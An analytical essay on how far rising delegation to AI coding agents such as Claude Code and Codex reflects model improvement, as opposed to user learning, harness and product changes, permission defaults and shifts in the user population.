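Following the same people over time keeps differences between people out of the comparison. Hicke and Tomlinson followed people who started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They divided each person's active days into four parts and compared the first with the last.

Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and their tasks became 0–2% more likely to be completed. Changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large, and differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. Future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped light users by the date they joined and found that later arrivals had different habits and were driving the overall trend.

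If Claude Code users are similar to Bing Copilot users, much of the difference between people with ten sessions and people with 750 was there from the start. But users probably have more to learn about an agent than about a chatbot. About half or more of the requests to Bing Copilot in that period were simple factual questions, which leave little to delegate. The completion labels were also unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they both checked.

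Other research also suggests that habits are stable. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settle early into a way of phrasing requests, though they respond somewhat to new model versions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 1,712 people who used a practice platform both before and after the release of ChatGPT. These established users didn't move towards the style of practice that the paper links to AI, so the difference between older and newer groups came mainly from who was joining.

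Even a complete record of the same people over time couldn't show whether they delegate more because they have had more practice or because the available models have improved, since both happen at once. Comparing people who join at different times would help separate the two. If people who join in June delegate more in their first week than similar people did in January, practice with the product can't be the reason, though they may have practised with a rival product. Keeping a random group of users on an old model would also show how much delegation rises without a better one.

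### How far delegation could rise with a frozen model

The size of the deployment overhang determines how long delegation could keep rising without better models. Anthropic's comparison of turn lengths with METR's time horizon can't establish that an overhang exists, but OpenAI's records of its own staff provide better evidence.

In January 2026, more than half of the AI output generated by OpenAI's engineers already came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. In functions such as legal and recruiting, the share was close to zero. According to Johnston and colleagues, it reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. During this period, OpenAI ran training sessions and encouraged staff across the company to use Codex. Many of these employees were probably discovering uses that had been possible for some time. But the tools were also improving, and people can move from ChatGPT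 to Codex without delegating larger tasks.

A simple equation illustrates how much delegation could grow through learning alone, with no change in the model. Let c be the share of a person's work that an AI system can do well enough, and d the share she delegates. If she closes a fraction r of the gap between c and d each month, the next month's share is d + r(c − d). Suppose c is 60%, d starts at 20% and r is one-tenth. She then delegates about 39% of her work after six months and 49% after a year.

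This growth slows as the gap closes. The first month adds 4 percentage points and the twelfth adds about 1.3, and d can never exceed 60%. Learning can therefore explain a temporary rise much more easily than a sustained one. If the same people kept delegating more at a steady rate for several years, c would almost certainly have to be rising too. Most published series on agents cover less than a year, which is too short to show whether d is slowly approaching a fixed limit or the limit is rising.

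### Learning as evidence of capability

Learning and capability overlap as explanations, because users learn to trust an agent partly by seeing what works. If c were only 10% in the example above, the same person would delegate too much at the start, and practice would teach her to delegate less. When experienced users choose to delegate more, that is some evidence that the agent's work is usable, even if practice is the immediate cause.

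The rising complexity of delegated tasks is weak evidence of when models improved, because people may discover an ability long after it appears. Cursor's data may show such a delay. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi summarises research with Sarkar on developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period in which Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out. Developers first sent more requests of similar complexity, and started to send more complex ones after a lag of four to six weeks. Over the whole period, high-complexity messages increased by 68% and low-complexity messages by 22%. Melas-Kyriazi reports the hypothesis that developers needed time to discover what the better models could do, and companies needed time to change their workflows.

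The timing fits a slow response to the earlier models, but most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so some of the growth may have been a quick response to a newer model. Melas-Kyriazi also describes no comparison group that kept using the old models, so developers might have taken on harder work through practice alone.

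Users can also come to trust an agent too much. Someone who has auto-approved 200 sessions without noticing a problem may have stopped looking. Trust reflects capability only when users find out about failures. They see a failed test within minutes but may not discover a security flaw for years. Growing trust is therefore better evidence that an agent's code runs than that it is secure.

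## Changes in products and tools

Even with the same model, people leave more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. A company can therefore raise the measured autonomy of its AI by improving the software around the model, and Anthropic released changes to Claude Code almost every week between March and September 2026. But some of those changes were probably useful only because the models had improved, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from the models'.

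### How a harness keeps an agent going

A programmer who asks for help with a failing test in a chat window that can't access her files has to paste in the code, copy the answer into her editor, run the test and paste in the error message, perhaps five times. If the model can edit files and run commands, it can do all five rounds after a single message. Anthropic's classifier would probably label the first conversation a feedback loop and the second directive. The second would also have a longer turn and more tool calls, though the model solved the same problem in both.

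Other parts of a harness remove other reasons for the agent to stop. In a planning mode, the agent writes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything. This adds an interruption at the start, but correcting the plan may leave the user less to correct later. Claude Code gained an early version of Ultraplan in April 2026, according to *What's new*, Anthropic's weekly digest of Claude Code features. Ultraplan drafts the plan on Anthropic's servers, and the user comments on the draft in a web editor before the work begins.

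Long jobs can also fail because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Subagents help because one can search a large codebase and return only the relevant lines to the main agent. Harnesses also make room by summarising old material, which is called compaction. In October 2026, Anthropic extended one form of compaction to its desktop app and to the code editor VS Code. If a user leaves a very long conversation idle, Claude Code prepares a summary and may continue from it when the user returns.

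Since May 2026, Claude Code users have been able to set a goal, such as getting every test to pass, and Anthropic says Claude then keeps working across turns until the goal is met. This directly affects the measurement of autonomy, because without the feature the agent might have stopped halfway and waited for someone to type "continue".

### Permission defaults

Requests for permission interrupt long jobs, and the agent has to wait until the user notices each one. Yet users approve 97% of these requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If each request has an independent 3% chance of rejection, a job with 20 requests has a 54% chance of finishing without a rejection, and a job with 50 requests has a 22% chance.

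Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that checks each action and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. Anthropic released a preview in March 2026 and made auto mode the default on 14 August for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it.

This change makes permission settings a worse measure of trust. Anthropic's February study found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newcomers, which might reflect growing trust. Since August, a newcomer may let Claude act without asking because she has never opened the settings. If Anthropic repeated the study and counted auto mode as automatic approval, newcomers would appear much more trusting than before.

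Manual approval may have involved little supervision. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users seem to think harder about larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. A user who stops approving individual commands may therefore give up little real control, even though her records show a large increase in the AI's autonomy.

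At companies on Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, people who used it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Auto mode may not have caused the increase, because more active programmers may have been more likely to turn it on.

The August switch could provide better evidence. Anthropic's weekly digest lists no new Claude model between late July and the end of August, and Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves. If turns lengthened after 14 August on the plans where the default changed, but not among Enterprise customers, the new default would be the likely cause. The size of the difference would show how much a single setting can lengthen turns without a better model.

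### Skills

Users can save reusable instructions, called skills, for particular kinds of task, so that they have less to explain each time. Someone who prepares a sales report every Monday might need six messages to explain where the figures are, which ones to exclude and how to lay out the tables. If she saves these instructions as a skill, she can start the same work with one line. Her agent will then seem more autonomous, although she has made the same decisions in advance.

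The share of weekly Codex users who used skills rose about fivefold between March and June 2026, to 26.6%. Johnston and colleagues found that by 11 June the share was 25.7% among individual users, 30.4% among organisational users and 96.2% among OpenAI's own staff. Much of the growth came from skills that users or their organisations had written, and from plugins, which package skills with connections to other software. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* announced more than 90 additional plugins.

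The fivefold rise doesn't mean that Codex users relied on skills five times as much, because one use in a week is enough to count and the total includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation. Still, the rise overlaps with the growth in day-long requests, and skills could have contributed to that growth by making large tasks easier to describe. Johnston and colleagues could check this by comparing people's requests before and after they started using skills, though people may have started using them because they had larger tasks to delegate.

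Skills can also improve results. Given an instruction to check every total against the accounts, for example, a model will catch mistakes it would otherwise miss. But the model has to be good enough to follow several pages of instructions, so skills become more useful as models improve.

### When the products changed

The table lists some of the main product changes alongside the usage trends from earlier sections. The 2026 Claude Code dates come from Anthropic's announcements. The October 2025 dates come from Claude Fast, an independent site that reproduces the release notes, and the Codex date comes from *Codex CLI in 2026* (2026), an independent guide.

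| Date | Product change | Usage trend at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 October 2025 | Claude Code gains a subagent for searching code and lets slow commands continue in the background | Longest Claude Code turns, October 2025 to January 2026 |
| 16 March 2026 | Codex subagents become generally available, with up to six at once | Size of Codex requests, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 23–27 March 2026 | Claude Code previews auto mode | Value and success of Claude Code sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 |
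| 13–17 April 2026 | Claude Code gains Claude Opus 4.7, a new effort level and scheduled agents | The same Claude Code sessions |
| 11–15 May 2026 | Claude Code users can set a goal for Claude to work towards | Work that Claude leads inside Anthropic, February to August 2026 |
| 25–29 May 2026 | Claude Code gains Claude Opus 4.8 and can coordinate hundreds of subagents | The same work inside Anthropic |
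| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on three Claude plans | The same work inside Anthropic |

The October changes came early in the period when the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled. Claude Code had previously killed commands that ran too long, so running them in the background instead could have let some jobs continue that would otherwise have failed. This fits Anthropic's view that product improvements helped lengthen turns.

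In two of the weeks in the table, Anthropic released a new model and new features together. If delegation jumped in late May, for instance, an analyst couldn't tell from the release date alone whether Opus 4.8 or the new way of coordinating subagents was responsible. They would need to compare people who had both the new model and the new feature with people who had only the model.

### The same model in two products

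The best evidence that products matter comes from the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index. Average autonomy, on Anthropic's five-point scale, was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output compared, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

About a third of the overall gap, or 0.12 points, came from differences in what people produced. The other two thirds, about 0.25 points, came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work, such as blog posts, which typically took 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code.

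Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining the gap. Opus, its more capable model line, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. However, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead among conversations that used Sonnet.

That conclusion is reasonable for this comparison, but it doesn't extend to trends over time. The products compared differ greatly, from a chat window to a coding agent, while the models differ only modestly and were available in the same few months. A year of progress may change models far more than the step from Sonnet to Opus does. Some of the 0.26 points may also come from differences in what people produced. If that share is the same as in the overall gap, only about 0.17 points would come from people delegating more of the same work.

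People also choose which product to use, and that choice could explain the remaining difference in Anthropic's comparison. Someone who wants to develop an essay through discussion will probably open a chat window. Someone who publishes product updates every week may keep the drafts, style guide and past posts in one folder and run Claude Code on it with a standard prompt. Both produce blog posts, but the second person had decided to delegate the writing before she chose the tool. A classifier may also rate Claude Code higher because its transcripts contain long runs of actions, even when the user made most of the decisions.

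### The same request in two products

Perplexity has made a closer comparison using two of its own products. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that can run code, create files and operate other software. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had sent nearly identical opening requests to both products between February and May 2026. They used software to score the similarity of each person's requests, then analysed 10,000 pairs that scored above 0.99 out of 1, from 8,357 people.

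| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average working time per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median working time per session | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| User messages per session | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Sessions that paused for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user interrupted | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Responses that led to signs of dissatisfaction | 16.6% | 10.8% |

Computer worked 48 times as long on average, yet people sent it nearly twice as many messages. Measuring autonomy by counting human messages would therefore make Computer look like the less autonomous product, even though it did far more work between messages. People may have sent more messages partly because a finished spreadsheet gives them more to respond to than a written answer does.

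The same person sent both of the matching requests, so differences between people can't explain these results, and differences between tasks can explain very little. But Yang and colleagues included a Computer session only if the agent took an action, such as running code or creating a file. This removed the sessions in which Computer behaved like Search, so the average gap in working time is larger than it would be across all matching requests. People may also have turned to Computer because Search had just given them a poor answer, which would overstate dissatisfaction with Search. Yang and colleagues also don't report whether both products ran the same model, so the gap could reflect a better model as well as better tools.

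They also estimate that Computer reduced the time needed for these tasks from 269 minutes to 36, but this depends heavily on their assumptions. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of machine time and an assumed ten minutes of human oversight. The 269 minutes are the sum of the times they assumed a person would need for each of the agent's actions, such as five minutes for running a command and 15 for writing a file. If the agent needs four attempts to write a working file, this method counts an hour of human work as saved, though a person might have needed only one attempt.

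As a check, Yang and colleagues had a language model estimate the human time from the request alone, and it gave an average of 227 minutes. They also calculate that Computer would still save time even if their time estimates for individual actions were up to seven times too long. Computer therefore probably saves time on these tasks, but how much is very uncertain.

In a separate sample of 5,000 people who used both products, requests to Computer were more demanding than requests to Search. Half were to create something, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of requests to Search. People may simply be sending their harder tasks to the product that can do them, in which case this difference would appear even if nobody had attempted anything they hadn't tried before.

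Yang and colleagues argue that some of the work is new, because 23% of Computer requests involved at least one occupational task that never appeared in the Search requests. But many tasks would be missing from Search by chance, because the list had 18,796 tasks and 5,000 Search requests can't cover them all. When the researchers used a list of 332 broader activities, fewer than 1% of Computer requests involved one that was absent from Search. They could measure the effect of chance by splitting the Search requests in half and counting how many tasks appear in only one half.

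### The capability of a model and of a system

Whether better tools and greater capability are competing explanations depends on whether "capability" refers to the model alone or to the model and its harness together. A model can't edit a file or run a test without a harness, so completing a task always takes both. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy for this combined system, as the most complex class of tasks it can complete from start to finish with acceptable reliability. The paper reports autonomy levels by harness as well as by model. By this definition, a better harness makes the agent more capable even if the model stays the same.

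Benchmark scores can depend on the harness too. Marcus suspects that harnesses and other added tools account for much of the recent progress on METR's chart. Running every model in the same harness makes comparisons between companies fairer, but a model may do better with tools designed for it.

It may be impossible to divide the credit uniquely between model and harness. Suppose an old model in an old harness completes 30% of a set of jobs. A new harness alone would raise this to 35%, a new model alone to 40%, and both together to 65%. If the company releases the model first, the model seems to add 10 points and the harness 25. If the harness comes first, it seems to add 5 points and the model 30. Most of the improvement appears only when people have both.

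The usefulness of Claude Code's system for coordinating hundreds of subagents probably depends on the model's ability. Anthropic says that Claude writes the script that organises the subagents, so the feature would add little to a model that wrote poor scripts. Companies also have more reason to build such features once their models can use them. Attributing all the resulting growth in delegation to the product would therefore understate the contribution of better models.

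Usage trends can be evidence of how capable a model and its harness are together, if the analyst also accounts for changes in users and tasks. This may be all a business needs to know when deciding what to delegate, since it will use both. To learn how much the models themselves have improved, a company would have to compare several models in the same version of its harness, ideally assigning them to users at random.

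A new harness can also reveal abilities that a model already had. If people delegate larger jobs to an old model as soon as its harness manages context better, the model itself hasn't improved. Earlier usage, and perhaps earlier benchmark scores, reflected only part of what it could do.

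## Changes in who uses AI and for what

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the average request on Claude.ai got slightly simpler. Programmers were moving work to Claude Code, students in some countries were on holiday, and new users were asking about sports results and the weather. Analysts have to separate out the effects of such changes in users and tasks before crediting any part of a trend to better models.

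### How an average can fall while every group rises

Suppose a study tracks how many minutes of work two groups of users delegate to a coding agent per session. Both groups delegate more over time, but the product becomes popular and new users come to account for most sessions.

| | Earlier share of sessions | Earlier average | Later share of sessions | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 80% | 30 minutes | 40% | 40 minutes |
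| New users | 20% | 10 minutes | 60% | 15 minutes |
| Everyone | 100% | 26 minutes | 100% | 25 minutes |

The overall average falls by a minute, which is the sum of these parts:

- Within-group change: if the shares had stayed the same, the average would have risen by 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 minutes.
- Composition: if each group had kept delegating as before, the shift towards new users would have changed the average by −0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = −8 minutes.
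- Interaction: the remaining −0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = −2 minutes arises because the group that gained most also shrank as a share of sessions.

In general, if group i starts with share s_i and average x_i, and Δ means "change in", then:

change in the average = Σ s_i Δx_i + Σ x_i Δs_i + Σ Δs_i Δx_i

Analysts can instead include the interaction by weighting the within-group gains by the later shares, which gives 7 minutes rather than 9.

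With only two groups, the composition part is the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. Here that is 40 percentage points times 20 minutes, or 8 minutes. The same calculation can check whether a change in the mix is large enough to explain a trend. In Anthropic's 2026 user survey, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 points lower for women than for men, after adjusting for occupation. Even if women's share of all sessions rose by 20 points, that gap would lower the overall automation rate by only about 1.5 points. Automation on Claude.ai fell by four points in the autumn of 2025, so a change in the balance of men and women is unlikely to be the main cause.

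### Simpler requests on Claude.ai

Anthropic compared a week of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 with its sample from the previous November:

| | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Average hourly wage for the tasks | $49.3 | $47.9 |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |
| Share of conversations in the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |

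The estimated time a person would need for the tasks also fell by about two minutes, but the classifier judged people slightly less able than before to do them without AI.

The wage figure can't measure whether people brought harder versions of the same tasks. Anthropic matches each conversation to an occupational task and uses the average wage of American workers who do that task. A request for a ten-line script and one for a trading platform get the same wage if both match the same programming task. The fall of $1.40 therefore reflects only a change in the mix of tasks, which Anthropic attributes mostly to a rise in simple factual questions and a drop in coding.

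The fall in coursework, from 19% to 12% of use, is one of several possible causes of the rise in personal use. Anthropic attributes some of that fall to winter breaks. If all other uses had kept their relative proportions, the fall in coursework would have raised personal use from 35% to 38%, about three points of the seven-point rise.

New users probably account for less of the rise in personal use. Among the newest users, 44% of conversations were personal, compared with 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. With a six-point gap, even a 20-point rise in newcomers' share of conversations would add only 1.2 points to the personal share. Much of the remaining rise may come from work moving to other products, or from established users asking more personal questions.

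Newcomers are also unlikely to explain the whole fall in the schooling level of prompts. Anthropic found that prompts required almost one more year of schooling for each additional year since the user had signed up. At that rate, the average time since sign-up would have to fall by nearly four months to lower the level by 0.3 years. If the average November conversation came from someone who had joined a year earlier, those users would have been on Claude for 15 months by February. People who joined after November would then have to supply about half of all February conversations to bring the average down far enough.

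Anthropic still sees a familiar adoption pattern, in which early adopters have specific, valuable uses and later ones bring a wider range of everyday tasks. Its comparison between countries offers some support, since use in some poorer countries is more complex than in richer ones. Anthropic's explanation is that early adopters still dominate where few people use Claude.

### Coding work moves to agents

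When a valuable kind of work moves from one product to another, it can lower the average task value on the first product and raise it on the second. Suppose a chat product handles 40 coding tasks worth $60 each and 60 other tasks worth $40 each, for an average of $48. An agent product handles 50 of each kind, for an average of $50. If 20 coding tasks then move from chat to the agent, the chat average falls to $45 and the agent average rises to about $51.70. People are requesting the same 200 tasks as before, but an observer could conclude from the averages that chat users had become less ambitious and agent users more so.

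Anthropic's data follow this pattern. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in API traffic, which includes Claude Code. Since Anthropic's first report, the average value of tasks has also fallen on Claude.ai and risen in the API.

Combining the products' data would remove the effect of work moving between them, but Anthropic's published figures are hard to combine. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, while Claude Code splits a job into many API calls. If the 20 coding tasks in the example became 200 API records, a simple combined average would rise only because of how the records are counted. An analyst would first have to group the API calls back into jobs.

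Early adopters can also be unusually heavy users. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the 28 days before 11 June 2026, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for all those active users. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Agents write more per task than chatbots, so the Codex users may not have been such heavy users before they switched. But if they were, early averages for Codex reflect enthusiasts' use and could fall as more typical users adopt it.

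### Weekends, terms and holidays

The mix of requests also differs between weekdays and weekends. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This makes little difference to monthly figures. February 2026 had eight weekend days and May had ten, which would raise May's personal share by only about half a point if people used Claude equally every day. Weekends can distort single-day figures more, but they don't affect OpenAI's reported growth in daily agent time from 7 April to 11 June, because both dates were weekdays.

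People use Claude for less work at night and on weekends, but Anthropic found that the work they do bring then is more typical of highly paid occupations. Weekend use could therefore lower the average value of all conversations while raising the average for work conversations.

Weekend use of Claude Code also gives some support to Anthropic's suggestion that holiday hobby projects lengthened the tool's longest turns. On weekends, people use it less for backend architecture, API debugging and data storage, and more for designing AI agents, automated trading and games. Games, apps and websites are among the outputs for which chat and Cowork users leave most decisions to Claude. A few weeks of holiday could therefore raise autonomy even if the model did not improve.

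Anthropic could test this by checking whether the longest turns are longer on ordinary weekends than on weekdays. Its published chart averages over seven days, so it can't show this difference. Comparing one January with the next would also remove most of the holiday effect, but the published series is too short to do so.

### Newcomers to coding agents

The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the longest turns got shorter. The formula above applies to averages, not to the 99.9th percentile that Anthropic tracks, but an analyst can apply it to the share of turns longer than a fixed length.

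An influx of newcomers can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even as experienced users run long turns more often. Suppose 0.12% of experienced users' turns and 0.02% of newcomers' turns run past 45 minutes. If experienced users supply 80% of turns, then 0.1% of all turns pass 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. Now suppose newcomers come to supply half of all turns, and the share of long turns rises to 0.15% among experienced users but stays at 0.02% among newcomers. The overall share falls to 0.085%, and the 99.9th percentile drops below 45 minutes. Anthropic says it can't measure such influences separately and observes only their net result.

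Codex has gained many users who aren't developers. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users, 189-fold among organisational users and 12-fold among its own staff. The Next Web put non-developers at 20% of Codex's five million weekly users in June, or about a million people. If their number had grown 150-fold overall, Codex would have had fewer than 7,000 non-developer users the previous August.

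The method may also exaggerate this growth. In their chart of user growth, Johnston and colleagues classify people by what they mostly used Codex for in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who used it in August but stopped by the spring has no requests in that period, so the August count may leave them out. A programmer who now mostly drafts documents may count as a non-developer in August too.

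Non-developers could raise or lower the average size of a request. A lawyer may ask Codex to reformat a contract, which is a small job. But someone who can't program may ask for a whole app, where a developer would ask for a single function.

The arrival of non-developers probably can't explain the whole rise in day-long requests. The share of sampled individual users who made at least one such request rose by 23.5 points between December and May. If developers and non-developers had each remained as likely as before to make one, non-developers' share of users would have had to rise by at least 23.5 points in five months. A rise of exactly 23.5 points would have been enough only if every non-developer made a day-long request each month and no developer did. With a larger rise, the gap between the two groups could have been smaller, but it would still have had to be very large. Some people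 in at least one of the groups almost certainly became more likely to make such requests.

Growth within companies is also uneven. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the number of weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers has grown 108-fold in legal roles, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and fivefold in engineering since February 2026. These multiples don't show which group added the most users. If a company's legal users grew from 10 to 1,080 and its engineering users from 10,000 to 50,000, engineers would account for 40,000 of the 41,070 new users.

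### OpenAI's staff and everyone else

Johnston and colleagues found large differences between OpenAI's own staff and outside users in June 2026:

| | Active users who had used Codex recently | Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |

Use differs this much even where the same model is available, so they conclude that adoption also depends on factors such as access to relevant files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and procedures for reviewing the agents' work.

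Part of the gap must come from what people want rather than from what models can do. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes has no reason to switch to a coding agent, however good it gets. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show how much improvements in models contributed to growth within each group.

OpenAI says its average worker produced less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025, and more than 85% by June 2026. New hires alone could explain that rise only if they made up at least three quarters of the staff, so most of the change must have happened among existing employees. Their models, tools and training were all changing during those months, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

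The token shares also give much more weight to heavy users. At companies outside OpenAI for which they had good job-title data, Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens on Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. Suppose seven of ten engineers use only ChatGPT and produce a million tokens each, while the other three use only Codex and produce 18 million each. The average engineer's Codex share is 30%, but Codex's share of all tokens is about 89%. The average engineer's share is a better guide to how widely engineers have adopted agents.

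Even a fair count of tokens doesn't measure how much work people delegate. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that Codex's share of tokens reflects both how often people use it and how much output each task produces.

OpenAI also found a widening gap in usage among its enterprise customers. In June, the heaviest-using tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI says both groups have access to the same models. Better models may still have helped widen the gap, because a stronger agent helps most where staff already have the tools and habits to use it.

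However, OpenAI re-ranks the firms each month, so the top tenth in June may include different firms from the top tenth in January. Suppose ten firms take turns running a huge one-month software project. Each month one firm will look far ahead, even though all ten use AI equally over the ten months. The gap could widen because these temporary projects got bigger. Tracking January's top firms through to June would show whether they pulled further ahead.

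### Trends that hold within groups

Some published trends hold within individual groups of users or tasks, so a change in the mix of those groups can't fully explain them. The estimated value of Claude Code sessions rose within building, operating and fixing work. Success rates in code-changing sessions rose both for people in software occupations and for everyone else. Across all sessions, Anthropic found that people in software occupations reached verified success 30% of the time, compared with 26% for everyone else. More users from outside software would probably have lowered the overall rate.

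Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's share of tokens among organisational users rose in every job function and at every level of seniority. At OpenAI, the median worker's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT rose at least tenfold in every job function between November 2025 and June 2026. These increases are strong evidence that the switch to agents was widespread, but weaker evidence that people delegated harder work, since agents use more tokens regardless of difficulty.

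Anthropic's internal figures could reflect changes in its workforce. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior roles have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, so its average engineer may have become more senior. Their finding that output rose among the same employees avoids this problem.

The main figures for day-long Codex requests and for the longest Claude Code turns combine all kinds of users, so they are harder to interpret. However, the Codex increase is so large that a change in the mix of users is unlikely to explain all of it.

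If a group is too broad, a trend within it can still come from a change in the group's makeup. "Building" sessions might have become more valuable because professional developers replaced hobbyists, even if neither group changed its requests. Splitting sessions by model has a similar problem. Anthropic found that people on Claude.ai used Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks but 12% of tutors' tasks. If Opus sessions involve harder work, that may be because people choose Opus for harder tasks.

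Companies could publish a full breakdown of a rise in autonomy, much as Anthropic did for the autonomy gap between Claude Code and its chat and office products. In the same 2026 report, Anthropic calculated that differences in what people produce explain about 44% of the tendency for conversations about higher-paid work to use more tokens. Using the same method to compare two dates would show how much of a rise in autonomy came from changes in what people produce.

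Removing every composition effect could also hide some of the effect of better models, because better models can attract new users. OpenAI attributes some of the recent growth in non-technical work to improvements in its models' training. But it also released Codex apps for macOS and Windows and opened Codex to its Free and Go plans, so people who would not have used the original command-line version could try it. Suppose a lawyer starts using Codex because a new model can handle contracts. If she delegates ten minutes of work at a time, she may lower the average task length. The decomposition would then count her arrival as a negative composition effect, even though a better model caused it.

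## Whether usage trends add to what benchmarks show

Benchmarks show that models have improved at test problems, but not how far the improvement carries over to ordinary work. Usage records could help answer that, but so far they help only a little, because delegation would probably have risen even without better models, and because usage figures and benchmark scores share some sources of error.

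### What real work can add

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its tests and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work holistically instead of by algorithm. Real requests are messier still, and METR gives this as one reason to study transcripts. It adds that transcripts can reveal kinds of failure that a curated benchmark may miss.

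Usage data can show differences between kinds of task that a single time horizon would hide. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents succeeded at 79% of its researchers' requests to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Some of that difference may reflect task length, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing such code.

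Users can also keep giving AI larger jobs, whereas METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. But measures based on usage have upper limits too. Once 70% of Codex users make a request worth an hour or more, that share can't double again. If a classifier can't distinguish a two-week job from a two-month one, it won't detect growth beyond two weeks.

Unlike a failed benchmark task, a failed request can waste a user's afternoon. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of usage data. One of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. These users had good reason to care about quality, but they weren't relying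 on Claude completely, since people usually adapted its output before using it.

A failed attempt costs some users less than others. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents heavily enough to cost $2,400 a day at list prices, but Johnston and colleagues describe usage inside the company as cheap at the margin. The same usage by a customer who paid that bill would be much stronger evidence that the work was useful.

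### Where the two kinds of evidence overlap

Usage and benchmarks are linked in several ways, some better documented than others. Agreement between them is therefore less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

The same companies publish both usage figures and benchmark results. OpenAI's November report contains its agents' success rates and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Companies also choose what to measure and when to start, so they can pick the more impressive of two correct figures. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who make a day-long request has risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Measured from December, the rise is 12-fold.

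Companies can also withhold evidence from outsiders. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to protect confidential information. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would if they could see that evidence.

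Selective publication could make a rising trend almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a company tracks ten independent measures, each with a 60% chance of rising even if its models don't improve. If the company publishes only the measures that rise, there is a 99.99% chance that readers will see at least one rise even without any improvement in the models. There is no sign of selection this severe. Anthropic, for instance, published the fall in automation on Claude.ai.

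Models made by the same companies also label most of the usage records. In the pilot, Anthropic warned that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Tests of the labels have had mixed results. METR compared a GPT-5 judge's time estimates with 34 human ones and found a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, with estimates typically within a factor of two or three. Anthropic had found a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software tickets. Usage figures share this weakness, but METR's task results mostly avoid it because programs score the tasks, though METR does use language models to help detect cheating.

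The harness is another documented link between usage trends and benchmark results. METR chooses a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, for each model it tests. If Anthropic improves how Claude Code handles long jobs, users' turns could get longer and a model that METR tests in Claude Code could get a longer time horizon, without any change to the model.

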